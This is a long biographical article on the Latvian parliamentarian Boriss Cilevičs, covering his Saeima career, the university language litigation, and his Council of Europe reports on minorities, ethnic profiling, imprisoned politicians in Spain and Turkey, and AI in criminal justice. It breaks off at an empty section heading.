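# Boriss Cilevičs: Latvian parliamentarian and Council of Europe rapporteur

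## Who is Boriss Cilevičs, and what was his career in Latvia?

Boriss Cilevičs (born in Daugavpils in 1956; also written Boris Tsilevitch or Tsilevich) is a Latvian politician who worked as a physicist and computer scientist before he turned to human rights. He sat in the Saeima, Latvia's 100-seat parliament, from 1998 to 2022. Outside Latvia, he is known mostly for his work in Strasbourg, where he was a member of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe for 24 years. He wrote the Assembly's report on artificial intelligence in policing and criminal justice, and a far more contested one that urged Spain to release imprisoned Catalan politicians.

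The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its European Convention on Human Rights is the treaty under which people can take their own governments to the European Court of Human Rights. Governments make the organisation's decisions through the Committee of Ministers. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) consists of members of national parliaments, which send them to Strasbourg for a few weeks a year. Members who lose their national seats eventually lose their Assembly seats too.

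A subject usually reaches the Assembly through a motion, a short text in which several members ask it to consider the matter. A committee then appoints one of its members as rapporteur, who investigates the subject and drafts a report and the texts the Assembly will vote on. These can be resolutions, which state the Assembly's own position, or recommendations, which ask the Committee of Ministers to act. Neither binds any state, so a rapporteur has to rely on persuasion.

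### From physics to the Popular Front

In *Boriss Cilevics* (2021), an interview with the Catalan news site VilaWeb, Cilevičs said that he had "lived two different lives". The first was in science. He earned a physics degree at the Latvian State University in 1978 and finished graduate study in theoretical and mathematical physics in 1981, with the Soviet degree of candidate of sciences, roughly a doctorate. He worked at Alfa, a microprocessor plant, and from 1988 to 1991 as a researcher at the university's Institute of Mathematics and Computer Science. He specialised in mathematical modelling, which means describing a process in equations and computing how it behaves. According to the fact file in T-invariant's *Boris Tsilevich*, a February 2026 interview with an outlet that covers scientists, he has written more than 30 papers applying such models to education and other fields.

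Cilevičs told VilaWeb that human rights had always interested him, but that he had no way to get involved in the Soviet Union until the second half of the 1980s. He then read up on the subject, learned languages and joined the Popular Front of Latvia, the mass movement that campaigned for independence, as an activist rather than a leader. Nearly half of Latvia's population spoke Russian. The Front's leadership wanted their support, but its grassroots had what Cilevičs called a clearly nationalist streak, a tension that persisted throughout his career. He wanted Latvia to be independent and to become a democracy that included its minorities. He does not regard the second aim as fully achieved.

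By then he was also helping set up Latvia's first human rights groups. After independence he led some of them, wrote for newspapers and worked in television. In a 2021 Assembly speech, recorded in PACE's *Mr Boriss CILEVIČS*, he recalled joining international projects in the 1990s that helped Crimean Tatars return to the homeland from which Stalin had deported them. From 1996 to 1998 he sat on the Latvian president's advisory council on national minorities.

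### Citizenship and language

Cilevičs became a politician because of a dispute over who should be a citizen of the restored Latvian state. The Soviet Union had annexed Latvia in 1940, and many people moved there from other Soviet republics in the decades after the war. When Latvia regained independence in 1991, it treated itself as the continuation of the pre-war republic, so it recognised as citizens those who had been citizens before the annexation and their descendants. Most Soviet-era settlers and their children did not get citizenship automatically. They became "non-citizens", permanent residents who could not vote in Latvia's parliamentary or local elections.

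The line between citizens and non-citizens did not follow language exactly. Cilevičs told T-invariant that more than 40% of Latvia's Russians registered as citizens in 1991 because their families had lived there before the war. He added that most of today's non-citizens are second- or third-generation residents.

Latvian nationalists had a serious argument, since the occupation was illegal, the settlers came under its protection, and a small nation that had just escaped it had reason to be careful about who would decide its future. Cilevičs accepts part of this, saying that a person who knowingly moves to another country can fairly be held to its rules. But he thinks it makes no sense to apply that standard to people who moved within what was in practice one large state, some of them sent by the Communist youth league to build factories. They could hardly have foreseen that the state would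 break up. He calls the claim that Russians are not a minority in Latvia "nonsense", because Russians lived there under the Tsars.

The same dispute arose over language. Latvian law once allowed inspectors to strike a candidate off the ballot for speaking the state language too poorly. In 2001 the UN Human Rights Committee found in the Ignatāne case that this restricted the right to stand for election. The European Court of Human Rights later reached the same conclusion in a similar case, and Latvia dropped the provision.

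The political scientist Sergejs Potapkins (2026) observes in an article for the news site Meduza that the parties that took up these causes defended non-citizens who could not vote for them. He distinguishes two strands in the 1993 parliament. Equal Rights, with seven seats, grew out of a faction most of whose members had opposed independence. A list under Jānis Jurkāns, a Popular Front activist who had been independent Latvia's first foreign minister, won 13 seats and meant to work within the new state.

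Cilevičs was politically aligned with Jurkāns. He had earlier called for an organisation to unite the non-citizens, and in 1994 he helped found the National Harmony Party. He stood for the Saeima in 1995, lost, and became Jurkāns's parliamentary assistant.

### Seven terms in the Saeima

Cilevičs won a seat in parliament in 1998 and kept it in the elections of 2002, 2006, 2010, 2011, 2014 and 2018. In 2010 his party merged with two others to form Harmony (Saskaņa), a social-democratic party supported mostly by Russian speakers. Harmony first ran as the main party in an alliance, which won 29 seats in 2010 and 31 in 2011. On its own, it won 24 in 2014 and 23 in 2018. It came first in three elections in a row, but the other parties formed a government without it each time, so Cilevičs spent these years in opposition.

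That limited what he could do in Riga. The speaker's profile in the Council of Europe's *World Forum for Democracy 2017* lists him as vice-chair of the Saeima's human rights committee. In his *Declaration of Interests* of February 2020, Cilevičs also listed himself as chair of the Saeima's cooperation group with Israel, a member of four other such groups (Georgia, Italy, Japan and Iceland), and an unpaid member of the advisory council of the European Centre for Minority Issues, a research institute in Flensburg. None of these posts gave him power over Latvian policy, which helps explain why he did so much of his work in Strasbourg and, as the university case below shows, through the courts.

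He also served briefly in the European Parliament, an EU body separate from the Assembly. Countries about to join the EU sent observers from their national parliaments, and Cilevičs was one of Latvia's from 2003. He became a full member when Latvia joined in May 2004, and he served on the Committee on Petitions, which deals with complaints from the public. His membership ended that July, after Latvia held its first European election. In 2014 he tried to return, heading Harmony's list. The party won 13% of the vote and one seat. Latvian voters can mark individual candidates on a list up or down, and the seat went to his colleague Andrejs Mamikins.

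### The collapse of Harmony

In 2018 Harmony won 19.8% of the vote, or about 167,000 votes. In October 2022 it won 4.86%, or about 44,000 votes, and lost every seat because it fell just short of the 5% that a party needs to enter the Saeima. Cilevičs's parliamentary mandate ended on 1 November 2022. His place in the Assembly ended on 22 January 2023, according to PACE's membership record, *Mr Boriss CILEVIČS (Latvia, SOC)*.

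Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 caused most of Harmony's loss of support. Harmony condemned the war, and *Agrāk draugi, tagad* (2026), an account of the contest for Russian-speaking voters by the Latvian investigative outlet Re:Baltica, reports that those who disliked this clear stand turned away. Some had an alternative in For Stability!, a populist party that had split from Harmony in 2021 and entered the Saeima with 11 seats. Potapkins describes Harmony's strength as its ability to hold very different people together around the Russian language and shared interests. A war in which Russia was the aggressor made such an alliance very hard to maintain.

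The war is only part of the explanation. Re:Baltica also mentions the departure of several politicians and the loss of the party's most popular leader, former Riga mayor Nils Ušakovs, who left for the European Parliament in 2019, well before the invasion.

The party did not recover. It returned to an older name, Harmony Centre, for the election of 3 October 2026. Its campaign included "Traitors", an hour-long film in Russian about former allies, including Ušakovs. The list won 6,598 votes, or 0.8%. Daily Baltic's *Saskaņa votes to begin winding down the party* (2026), citing Latvian public broadcasting, reports that an extraordinary congress voted on 21 November to begin liquidating the party. The vote only began the process, so the summaries that already describe Harmony as dissolved are premature.

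The party's leader, Jānis Urbanovičs, blamed apathy and his own failure to revive the organisation. He had been unable to persuade three members of his board to stand. Another board member, Valērijs Agešins, blamed populism and a lack of unity, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Latvia's pro-Russian Harmony party votes to dissolve after parliamentary elections* (2026).

It is unclear whether Cilevičs stood for parliament in 2026. T-invariant listed him as a member of Harmony that February, but in the interview he spoke as "a private individual". Even if he had stood on Harmony's list, he would not have returned to parliament.

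### The university language case

Cilevičs's name still appears in law reports, although his party has lost support at the polls. In June 2018 the Saeima required private universities to teach in Latvian, with a few exceptions, as public ones already had to. Some exceptions allowed other official EU languages, for instance in programmes for foreign students, in joint degrees, or in up to a fifth of an ordinary degree. Russian is not an official EU language, so it was allowed in little beyond courses in language and culture. This was a large change for private universities, which had taught a good deal in both Russian and English.

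Cilevičs and 19 other members of the Saeima challenged the law in 2019, as Courthouse News reported. *Language litigation in the field of higher education*, by the Riga human rights lawyer Elizabete Krivcova (2023), gives the fullest chronology. She sympathises with the applicants, which may bias her praise of a ruling and makes her more convincing where she does not praise one.

The applicants told Latvia's Constitutional Court that the law violated the right to education, the right to property (here, the right to run a licensed business) and equality before the law. They did not invoke the article of the constitution that protects national minorities, and used the Council of Europe's Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities (the Minorities Convention) only as a supporting argument. This seems odd for a group that included one of Europe's better-known specialists in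 minority rights. Krivcova says the choice was tactical, because minority rights carried little weight in Latvian courts and a case built on them would have turned into an argument about historical justice.

The tactic worked at first. On 11 June 2020 the court held that the restrictions on private universities breached academic freedom, and that the Saeima had not considered milder measures. It set aside the business question and asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the law was compatible with freedom of establishment, the right to set up a business in another member state.

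In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 7 September 2022* (2022), case C-391/20, "Boriss Cilevičs and Others", the Court of Justice of the EU held that a member state may in principle require universities to teach only in its official language, if the rule is meant to protect its national identity and is necessary and proportionate. A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog (2025) notes that the judges examined only freedom of establishment and did not assess academic freedom as such.

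The case then returned to Riga, where the Constitutional Court ruled on 9 February 2023 that the limits on teaching in official EU languages were unconstitutional but the limits on other foreign languages were not. In practice, a private university could offer a degree in English but not in Russian, according to The Baltic Times' *Prohibition to implement programs in Russian at private universities*. Krivcova calls the ruling a Pyrrhic victory and thinks it left minority languages with less protection than before.

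In April 2021, the Saeima rewrote the law to comply with the first judgment. The new version allowed teaching in official EU languages, on condition that all of a university's programmes in the same subject group earned the highest accreditation grades. Members of the Saeima sued again, and on 28 June 2023 the Constitutional Court sided with them, mainly because parliament had not analysed the situation, consulted universities or paid proper attention to the earlier judgment. The court also found a breach of the Minorities Convention, for the first time in Latvia according to Krivcova. That finding was small and concerned programmes on the languages and cultures of Latvia's minorities. The Saeima had until 1 July 2024 to write new rules.

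Cilevičs describes the outcome more favourably than the rulings warrant. He told T-invariant that the EU judgment was "generally in our favor" and that the claim was "largely upheld". He is right that the EU court left Latvian judges to decide whether the law was proportionate, but it sided with Latvia on the main point, whether a state may impose its own language on private universities. "Largely upheld" is more accurate as a count of rulings, since the applicants won in June 2020, won in part in February 2023 and won again that June. But the February ruling was a defeat for Russian, the language at the centre of his political life, and the June ruling only partly made up for it. T-invariant's introduction goes further than he does and credits him with securing the right to teach in Russian at private universities. Whether a private university could open a Russian-language degree today depends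 on the rules that replaced the ones struck down.

He doubts that many would want to. Private universities used to attract students from Central Asia and the South Caucasus who wanted a European diploma but did not know enough English to study for one. He says that demand has disappeared now that Russian is no longer a neutral language.

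## What did he do in the Council of Europe's Assembly?

Cilevičs joined the Assembly on 25 January 1999, a few months after Latvian voters first elected him to parliament, and stayed until 22 January 2023. He alternated between terms as a full representative and terms as a substitute, who votes only when a full member of the national delegation is absent. The Assembly's own records list him from 1999, but Wikipedia dates his membership from 2011, possibly because he moved up from substitute to representative that January. He sat with the Socialists throughout and served four times as a vice-chair of their group.

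### His posts

The Assembly cannot bind states, but it elects the judges of the European Court of Human Rights. A government nominates three candidates, a committee interviews them and advises the Assembly, and the Assembly votes. Cilevičs chaired that committee from 12 January 2016 to 23 January 2018, so he ran the interviews, which largely determine a candidate's chances. In January 2022 he complained in the chamber that Poland had resubmitted the same three candidates the Assembly had rejected the previous April, partly because of how the government had selected them.

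His most influential post was chair of the Committee on Legal Affairs and Human Rights, which he held from 27 January 2020 to 23 January 2022. He told VilaWeb that he had led the committee since 2019, but the Assembly's record is more reliable. The chair steers the committee's agenda and sits on the Bureau, which plans the Assembly's work, and on the Standing Committee, which acts for the Assembly between sessions.

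He also chaired two sub-committees. These hold hearings and prepare material for their parent committee, so a chair mostly influences which subjects and witnesses get attention. According to PACE, he chaired the sub-committee on the rights of minorities from 11 April 2011 to 23 January 2012. T-invariant's fact file lists him as its first chair, in 2005–2007. The Assembly's entries for his sub-committees begin only in January 2007, so an earlier term is possible, but only the later one is on record. From 23 May 2022 until he left, he chaired the sub-committee on carrying out the Court's judgments, where members can press governments that have done little to comply with rulings against them.

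Cilevičs also sat on the Monitoring Committee for most of the years from 2007. The committee checks whether states keep the promises they made on joining the Council of Europe, and he reported for it on Georgia and later on Turkey. In his last speech, on 12 October 2022, he defended a critical report on Turkey against Ahmet Yıldız, a Turkish member, and denied that prejudice had influenced it.

T-invariant credits Cilevičs with more than 30 reports, though the total depends on which texts one counts as reports. His own website, cilevics.eu (2019), lists ten texts from 2010 to 2016, but three of them are opinions, in which one committee comments on another's report. The ten texts cover subjects including asylum, stateless children, the independence of the Strasbourg Court, and the overlap between the Council of Europe and an EU agency. Cilevičs was among the members who tabled the motions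 proposing the three reports described below.

### Minority protection in Europe

Much of his work concerned the Minorities Convention, the first legally binding treaty on minority rights. The Council of Europe adopted it in 1995, and it came into force in 1998. In *The Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities*, an older talk posted on his website in 2018, Cilevičs traced the Assembly's interest in the subject back to 1957 and conceded that the early work had limited effect.

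The treaty does not define a national minority. In 2003 Cilevičs took part, as a rapporteur, in another attempt to agree on a definition, but it failed. States therefore largely decide for themselves which groups qualify. Denmark recognises only the Germans of South Jutland. Luxembourg declared that it had no minorities and signed out of solidarity. An independent advisory committee reviews what states do and does not accept that they may choose arbitrarily.

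In *Minority protection in Europe*, Cilevičs (2010) assumed that the period of writing new standards was probably over and asked which political decisions determine whether states carry out the existing ones. He looked at four areas: the duties of local authorities, what happens when governments change, who the treaty covers, and whether minorities take part in public and economic life. He relied mainly on the advisory committee's findings, but also drew on a hearing with experts and visits to three countries.

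In Austria he visited Carinthia, which has a Slovene minority. The Constitutional Court had ruled in 2001 that municipalities where Slovenes had long made up at least 10% of the population should have road signs in both German and Slovene. The provincial governor criticised the ruling, and the authorities had still not carried it out when Cilevičs wrote his report. Officials in Vienna told him that Austria had implemented every decision of the court. They had a point in a narrow sense, because each decision formally concerned one sign in one village, but the Slovenes were asking for signs in about 200 villages. The provincial government did not meet him, despite several requests.

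He used Slovakia as his example of a change of government. Its Hungarian minority, almost 10% of the population, had gained a lot after its representatives joined the ruling coalition in 1998. A new coalition that included the Slovak National Party took over in 2006, and the budget for minority cultures fell from 160 million koruna that year to 80 million in 2007, then rose to 100 million in 2008.

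Greece had signed the Minorities Convention but not ratified it, and recognised only the Muslims of Western Thrace as a minority. In Florina, near the northern border, Cilevičs met people who called themselves Macedonians. The Strasbourg Court had held in 1998 that Greece violated their freedom of association by refusing to register a cultural society, the Home of Macedonian Civilisation. Greek courts still refused a new application, and the refusal became final in 2009. Cilevičs also took up the case of some 60,000 people, most of them ethnic Turks, who lost Greek citizenship between 1955 and 1998 under a law that applied only to citizens who were not ethnically Greek.

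He concluded from this that central governments are responsible for what their local authorities do, since a state cannot use its internal arrangements as an excuse for breaking a treaty. He also wanted states to stop making citizenship a general condition of protection. His examples included Russians in Latvia and Estonia, though he did not make either country a case study.

The committee adopted both of his draft texts unanimously in late 2009, and they went to the Standing Committee in March 2010, according to PACE's *Minority protection in Europe* (2010). Cilevičs had asked eight states (Andorra, Belgium, France, Greece, Iceland, Luxembourg, Monaco and Turkey) to ratify the treaty, but sixteen years later he listed the same eight for T-invariant as the states still outside it.

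### Ethnic profiling by police

In April 2018, Cilevičs, Ævarsdóttir and colleagues (2018) asked the Assembly, in *Ethnic profiling in Europe*, to look into police stopping people because of their colour, origin or religion. The Assembly had condemned the practice in 2014, but it had continued. The Committee on Equality and Non-Discrimination appointed Cilevičs rapporteur. In 2019 he held two hearings, met France's human rights ombudsman, Jacques Toubon, and attended a conference in Valencia where campaigners and police officers exchanged views. He had done much of the work before a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd in May 2020 and the subject became urgent to many more people.

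Cilevičs (2020) wrote in *Ethnic profiling in Europe* that the law allows police to use skin colour as part of a detailed description of a suspect in a particular crime, at a particular time and place, but not as a reason for suspicion in itself. The Strasbourg Court had ruled in 2005 that no difference in treatment based decisively on ethnic origin can be justified. In 2019, in a case about Roma in Romania, it found for the first time that the authorities had engaged in ethnic profiling.

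Most European states do not collect ethnic data on police stops, so he had to piece together the extent of the problem. According to Toubon, young men in France whom others see as Arab or Black were 20 times more likely than the rest of the population to have their identity checked. In London, the police stopped and searched 7.2 of every 1,000 Black people in March 2020 and 9.3 in April, the first full month of lockdown. Other figures came from surveys that asked people whether they thought a stop was ethnic profiling. Those surveys are good evidence of lost trust, but they cannot show why an officer made a stop.

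Cilevičs also argued that profiling is bad policing because it makes officers predictable, distracts them from behaviour, and discourages people from reporting crimes. This is plausible, but he supported it mainly with statements from officials, researchers and campaigners. He gave no figures on how often stops of different groups turned up evidence of a crime, which would have been the obvious test. His legal case does not depend on whether profiling works, since he considered it unlawful either way.

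He asked states to ban the practice explicitly and to require reasonable suspicion before a stop. He also wanted officers to hand out a receipt recording the reason for each stop, and independent bodies to handle complaints. French critics had worried about the time receipts would take, and he accepted that they might add to police work. He saw no need for new international rules. He gave computer-based profiling one paragraph, with a reference to his report on AI.

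The committee backed the draft unanimously on 27 November 2020. Lanna Hollo, a lawyer at the Justice Initiative who had testified to the committee, welcomed it but said that European countries had "yet to step up". The Assembly debated the text on 28 January 2021 and adopted it, according to PACE's *States must do more to stamp out ethnic profiling*.

### Politicians in prison in Spain and Turkey

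His most contested report began with a January 2019 motion, *Should politicians be prosecuted for statements made* (Cilevičs, Ævarsdóttir and colleagues, 2019), which raised the issue of prosecuting politicians for what they say in office. The motion singled out Spain and Turkey. Cilevičs became rapporteur and, from January 2020, also chaired the committee handling his report.

He took evidence from three former judges of the Strasbourg Court, one each from Belgium, Spain and Turkey, at a hearing in Berlin in November 2019. In February 2020 he spent four days in Spain, where he met prosecutors, ministry officials, Catalan politicians and some of the prisoners. On Turkey, he heard from a legal expert and exchanged written comments with the authorities and the HDP, a pro-Kurdish opposition party.

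In *Should politicians be prosecuted for statements made*, Cilevičs (2021) drew his legal test from the Court's judgments. Under this test, politicians may campaign even for changes that the constitution forbids, such as independence for a region, as long as their methods are peaceful and democratic and their aims are compatible with democracy and human rights. The test does not protect hate speech or calls for violence. He admitted that it was difficult to apply because neither Spain nor Turkey officially prosecuted the politicians concerned for their words. Spain's charges were for organising an illegal referendum and mass protests, and Turkey's were for supporting terrorism.

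He found the Turkish cases easier to judge. In 2016 parliament had lifted the immunity of at least 139 members at once, through a temporary constitutional amendment. Prosecutors reportedly treated a parliamentary question, about property the police had seized, as terrorist propaganda. The Strasbourg Court had ordered the release of the HDP's former co-chair, Selahattin Demirtaş, but Turkey had kept him in prison. The Turkish authorities replied that terrorist attacks had killed hundreds of people and that some HDP politicians had called dead militants martyrs. Cilevičs conceded that some of the quoted statements might count as hate speech, depending on their context, but he did not think this could account for so many prosecutions.

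The Spanish case concerned the Catalan independence referendum of 1 October 2017, which the regional government held although the Constitutional Court had suspended the law behind it. Two years later the Supreme Court sentenced nine Catalan leaders to between 9 and 13 years in prison for sedition, some of them also for misusing public money. Cilevičs agreed that the referendum was unconstitutional and that disobeying the court might deserve a penalty, but he objected to the sedition charge and the length of the sentences.

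In 2005, Spain had abolished the specific crime of organising an illegal referendum, which carried up to 5 years in prison. Sedition carried up to 15 years and required a "tumultuous uprising". Nobody disputed that the leaders had told their supporters to stay peaceful, and the Supreme Court praised two of them for their commitment to non-violence. The prosecution therefore argued that the size of the crowds had intimidated the police, a theory that became known as "violence without violence". Cilevičs did not see how a lawful protest could become a crime because many people came. Nine organisers were convicted of sedition, although the court had said that the demonstrators were exercising their rights and none of the demonstrators were charged.

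This is a strong argument, but he handled one piece of evidence badly. He wrote that Madrid and the Catalan government had given him similar casualty figures. Both did count 1,066 members of the public who received medical attention, five of them with serious injuries. But the interior ministry counted 431 injured police officers, while the Catalan government counted 12 who received medical care. The two may have been measuring different things, but he needed to explain the gap because the sedition charge depended on how much force the crowds had used.

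Spanish members from both main parties, including Socialists from his own group, published dissents. The Socialists argued that the court had punished the leaders for setting up a parallel legal order and mobilising crowds to obstruct judges' decisions, not for their opinions. They added that only judges can drop a prosecution, and that the Assembly was therefore asking the government to interfere with the courts. The conservative People's Party denied that the protests had been peaceful and said that other European countries treat such crimes similarly. Many Spaniards also resented that the same report covered Spain and Turkey.

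Cilevičs answered these points in the report and in his interview with VilaWeb. He said that the rule of law requires punishment, but that the punishment must be proportionate. He said the two countries were in completely different situations, but were the only ones in Europe where elected politicians had received long prison terms while in office. On his fellow Socialists, he said that a true friend tells you when you are wrong, and that most members of the Socialist group had voted for his text.

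His argument on proportionality was stronger than his critics', and two judges of Spain's own Constitutional Court had dissented on similar grounds. The objection about the separation of powers is harder to dismiss. Parliament can change the criminal code and the government can grant pardons, but in his draft he also told "the Spanish authorities" to drop the remaining prosecutions, and he didn't explain how they could do so without interfering with the courts.

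The Assembly adopted the text as Resolution 2381 on 21 June 2021, by 70 votes to 28 with 12 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe calls on Spain to reform criminal provisions* (2021). Members voted down the Spanish amendments one after another, according to El Nacional, a Catalan news site. Ara's *Council of Europe calls for release of Catalan political prisoners* reported that Spain's government called the text "inconsistent" but read it as support for the country's rule of law.

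The Spanish government announced the pardons hours before the Assembly voted. Cilevičs's draft had been public for two weeks by then and may have added to the pressure, but Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez also had his own reasons to seek a settlement in Catalonia. Cilevičs therefore claimed too much when he later told T-invariant that "we eventually secured their release".

A year later Cilevičs gave the Legal Affairs Committee, which he no longer chaired, a follow-up report on what the two countries had done. El Nacional (2022) reported that he credited Spain with releasing the prisoners but noted that the pardons were conditional and that the nine still could not hold public office. Spain had not reformed the law on sedition, and it was still seeking the extradition of Catalan politicians abroad. Prosecutors were also pursuing firefighters from Girona who had sounded their sirens outside a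 police barracks in protest. The Spanish and Catalan governments had met only twice for talks.

The Spanish members were better prepared this time and won amendments to Cilevičs's conclusions on Spain. He withdrew the whole section so that it would not be published in a distorted form. Pablo Hispán of the People's Party declared that the Council of Europe had backed Spain. That overstated the outcome, since PACE announced that the committee had also agreed to make the full follow-up public. Spain abolished the crime of sedition at the end of that year.

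### Why he gave up on minority rights

In his 2010 report, Cilevičs expected that fair treatment would make minorities part of the nation, and the report's summary ended with the point that contented minorities are in everyone's interest. By February 2026 he no longer believed this, and told T-invariant, "I think the concept of minority rights has exhausted itself."

Catalonia was a large part of the reason. As rapporteur he had refused to take a position on its status, but now, speaking as a private individual, he called the attempt to secede "utterly harmful and deadly to minority rights in general". He said the Catalans had about as much self-government as anyone could imagine and their leaders used it to try to leave, which he thought disproved the theory that a satisfied minority is a loyal one. He also points to South Ossetia, Abkhazia and Nagorno-Karabakh, and argues that every successful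 secession has grown out of some form of autonomy. He set out this case in a book chapter published in 2025.

The evidence is weaker than he makes it sound. He noted in his report on Spain that pro-independence parties won a majority of seats but not of votes in the Catalan election of December 2017, so it is hard to say that "the Catalans" tried to leave. Looking only at secessions also cannot show how often autonomy leads to one. Finland's Åland Islands, which he mentioned in 2010, have had autonomy for a century without breaking away. Nagorno-Karabakh is also an odd example of success, since Azerbaijan retook it in 2023.

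His other reasons concern the actions of Hungary and Russia. He accuses Hungary of using Hungarian minorities abroad as a political instrument, by giving their members citizenship and funding their parties. Russia did far more damage, he says, because its war made security the main consideration again and so largely destroyed the Council of Europe's system for protecting minorities. He takes one precedent seriously. Hitler used the German minority in the Sudetenland as a pretext for aggression against Czechoslovakia, and after 1945 hardly any government wanted to discuss minority rights.

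He sees the same change in the Strasbourg Court. It found no violation when Latvia banned private schooling in Russian, in a case brought by a man whom T-invariant calls Tengiz Djibouti. Cilevičs was troubled that the Court accepted a restriction on private education and weighed it in terms of security. He was not surprised that it let states choose the language of public schools, which it had done since 1968. He thinks the Court now allows states more control over private life in general, and does not attribute the ruling to a special bias against Russians.

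He does not want to copy France, which refuses to recognise minorities, because two centuries of that policy have not ended unrest in Brittany or Corsica. He is also wary of multiculturalism when it distributes benefits through communities, since people have to choose an identity to get help. He would prefer to make minority rights part of a general policy of equality and diversity. The state would stop arguing over who qualifies as a minority and would support people according to their needs, with teaching in their own language where necessary. One of his examples is a municipal building in Berlin where Russian-speaking clubs occupy a whole floor and quiz teams receive public grants, although Germany does not recognise Russians as a national minority.

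Some of this continues his earlier views. In 2010 he already wanted states to worry less about citizenship and labels, and that year's draft resolution included "full and effective equality", the phrase he now uses for his alternative. He has dropped the special legal category and the expectation that rights will produce loyalty. He admits that the alternative so far consists mostly of slogans and is itself in crisis. It would also leave minorities more dependent on whoever is in power. A new city government could cut the Berlin clubs' grants, for example, much as Slovakia's new coalition halved the budget for minority cultures in 2007.

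## How did he become rapporteur on AI in criminal justice?

Cilevičs proposed the subject himself. On 26 September 2018 he tabled a motion for the Assembly to examine the use of algorithms and artificial intelligence in criminal justice. The Assembly's Bureau referred it to the Legal Affairs Committee on 12 October 2018, and the committee appointed him rapporteur on 21 January 2019. *Justice by algorithm* (Cilevičs, 2020), his finished report, gives these dates but not the committee's reason for choosing him.

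### The motion

In their motion *Justice by algorithm*, Cilevičs, Ævarsdóttir and colleagues (2018) acknowledged that predictive systems had "in many ways proved effective" in policing, bail and sentencing, and that the authorities using them often valued them. Their first worry was that the public cannot examine the algorithms, because private companies usually supply the systems and treat the algorithms as commercial secrets. They also warned that if the input data reflect racial bias, the results will too, although they look neutral. Officials may also be reluctant to depart from a computer's recommendation, even where their own judgment ought to count. Finally, a police force that loses control of its data to a supplier may have to keep renewing the contract whatever it costs.

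Only the point about biased data concerned discrimination, Cilevičs's usual subject. The point about suppliers concerned public money as much as rights. Unlike his later motion on imprisoned politicians, this motion named no country, company or product, so the future rapporteur was free to choose which systems to study and no government had a reason to object.

Twenty-four members from 16 countries signed the motion. Fourteen were Socialists like Cilevičs, five belonged to the centre-right European People's Party group, three were liberals and two came from the left-wing UEL group. A motion needs 20 signatures from at least five national delegations, so the Socialists who signed could not have tabled it alone. One of the liberals, the Belgian Rik Daems, was the Assembly's president by the time the report came to a vote.

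### From motion to rapporteur

Most of the selection happens before a committee sees a motion. Under PACE's *Rules of Procedure of the Assembly* (1999, amended many times since), the president first decides whether a motion is in order. The Bureau can then refer it to a committee for a report, forward it for information only, or take no further action. Committee chairs, who sit on the Bureau, can argue for subjects their committees want. The Assembly or its Standing Committee has to ratify the Bureau's decision.

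The rules set no deadline for the Bureau. Vareikis (2019) noted in *Modification of various provisions of the Assembly's Rules of Procedure* that a motion could wait several weeks before anyone proposed what to do with it. Cilevičs's motion took 16 days. The committee then had two years to produce a report before the reference lapsed. Committees often asked for extensions and the Bureau granted them, although the Assembly's rules committee considered this a breach of the rules. The Legal Affairs Committee approved Cilevičs's report about a month before the deadline.

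The rules also list, in order, what committees should consider when they choose a rapporteur. Competence and availability come first, followed by fair distribution among the political groups, balance between men and women, and then balance between regions and countries. The distribution among groups uses the d'Hondt method, a formula that shares out posts roughly in proportion to each group's size. Nobody who is already working on five reports or opinions may take on another. This list comes from the edition of the rules now in force, so it may have differed a little in 2019.

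Under the rules, a member who proposes a subject has no claim to write the report, though custom may still favour that member. Cilevičs helped to propose the reports on minority protection, ethnic profiling, imprisoned politicians and AI, and he became rapporteur on all four. These cases do not establish a custom on their own, because they all involve one man and come from a list of reports he wrote. One would also have to count the cases in which a member proposed a subject and wanted to write the report but was not chosen.

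### Why the committee may have chosen him

Competence is the easiest criterion to argue from. Cilevičs had a physics degree and had worked in computing, which can't have been common on a committee that deals mainly with law. His research career had ended in 1991, though, long before police forces began buying machine-learning systems. His background would have helped him follow a technical argument, but it did not make him an expert on those systems.

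PACE's record shows that he had also served on the committee without a break since March 2005, sometimes as a full member and sometimes as an alternate standing in for one. He was its second vice-chair from January 2012 to January 2014.

The subject was also close to his other work. PACE's list of his 2018 motions includes one on ethnic profiling, dated five months before the one on AI. The two problems overlap because an algorithm that learns from old police records can reproduce any profiling by the officers who made them. He was therefore an obvious candidate if the committee wanted someone who understood discrimination by the police.

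Availability is a weaker argument for why he was chosen. During 2019 he was also working on ethnic profiling and on the politicians in Spain and Turkey, and in June he became first vice-chair of the Monitoring Committee. Several national delegations wanted to share reports among more members. In March 2019 Vareikis proposed lowering the limit from five reports at a time to three, and no more than two for any one committee. Cilevičs would have been at both limits. The current rules still allow five.

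The most likely explanation for his appointment is that he had brought the subject to the committee and was qualified to take it on. His position as chair cannot explain it, because in January 2019 he was only an alternate on the committee, for his Latvian colleague Inese Lībiņa-Egnere, and he became chair a year later. It is unknown whether the balance between political groups helped or hurt him, or whether anyone else wanted the job.

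### The Assembly's other work on AI

The Assembly had already addressed AI in 2017, when it adopted Recommendation 2102, on technological convergence, AI and human rights, which its culture and science committee had prepared. The recommendation said that lawmakers were finding it harder to keep up with technology and called for new forms of governance and international cooperation. It was very general, and Cilevičs used it as a starting point for a study of AI in criminal justice.

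PACE's *‘Enlarged’ Standing Committee* (2020) lists seven AI reports for debate on the same day. His covered policing and criminal justice, while other members' reports covered democratic governance, discrimination, healthcare, labour markets, self-driving vehicles and brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a machine. The Legal Affairs Committee was responsible for his report and the ones on vehicles and brain-computer interfaces, and it had begun work on autonomous weapons. Deborah Bergamini, an Italian member of the European People's Party group, wrote the broadest report, on democratic governance. *CoE parliamentarians call for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* records that members adopted her resolution unanimously.

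Dividing the subject by field let each committee work on what it knew, but some problems fell into two fields. Biased police data, for example, belonged both in Cilevičs's report and in the one on discrimination.

Cilevičs joined the Legal Affairs Committee's new sub-committee on AI and human rights on 4 March 2019. He was already rapporteur by then, so this seat did not help him get the job. Apart from a few short gaps, he stayed on the sub-committee until he left the Assembly.

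The most important change came from outside the Assembly in September 2019, a year after the motion, when the Committee of Ministers set up CAHAI, an intergovernmental committee to study whether Europe needed a legal framework for AI. CAHAI first met on 18–20 November 2019 and expected to adopt its study in December 2020. The motion had asked only for "possible recommendations" to governments. The Assembly now had a specific body to influence and a date by which to do it, and Cilevičs wrote that its AI reports would give CAHAI "important guidance".

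### The inquiry

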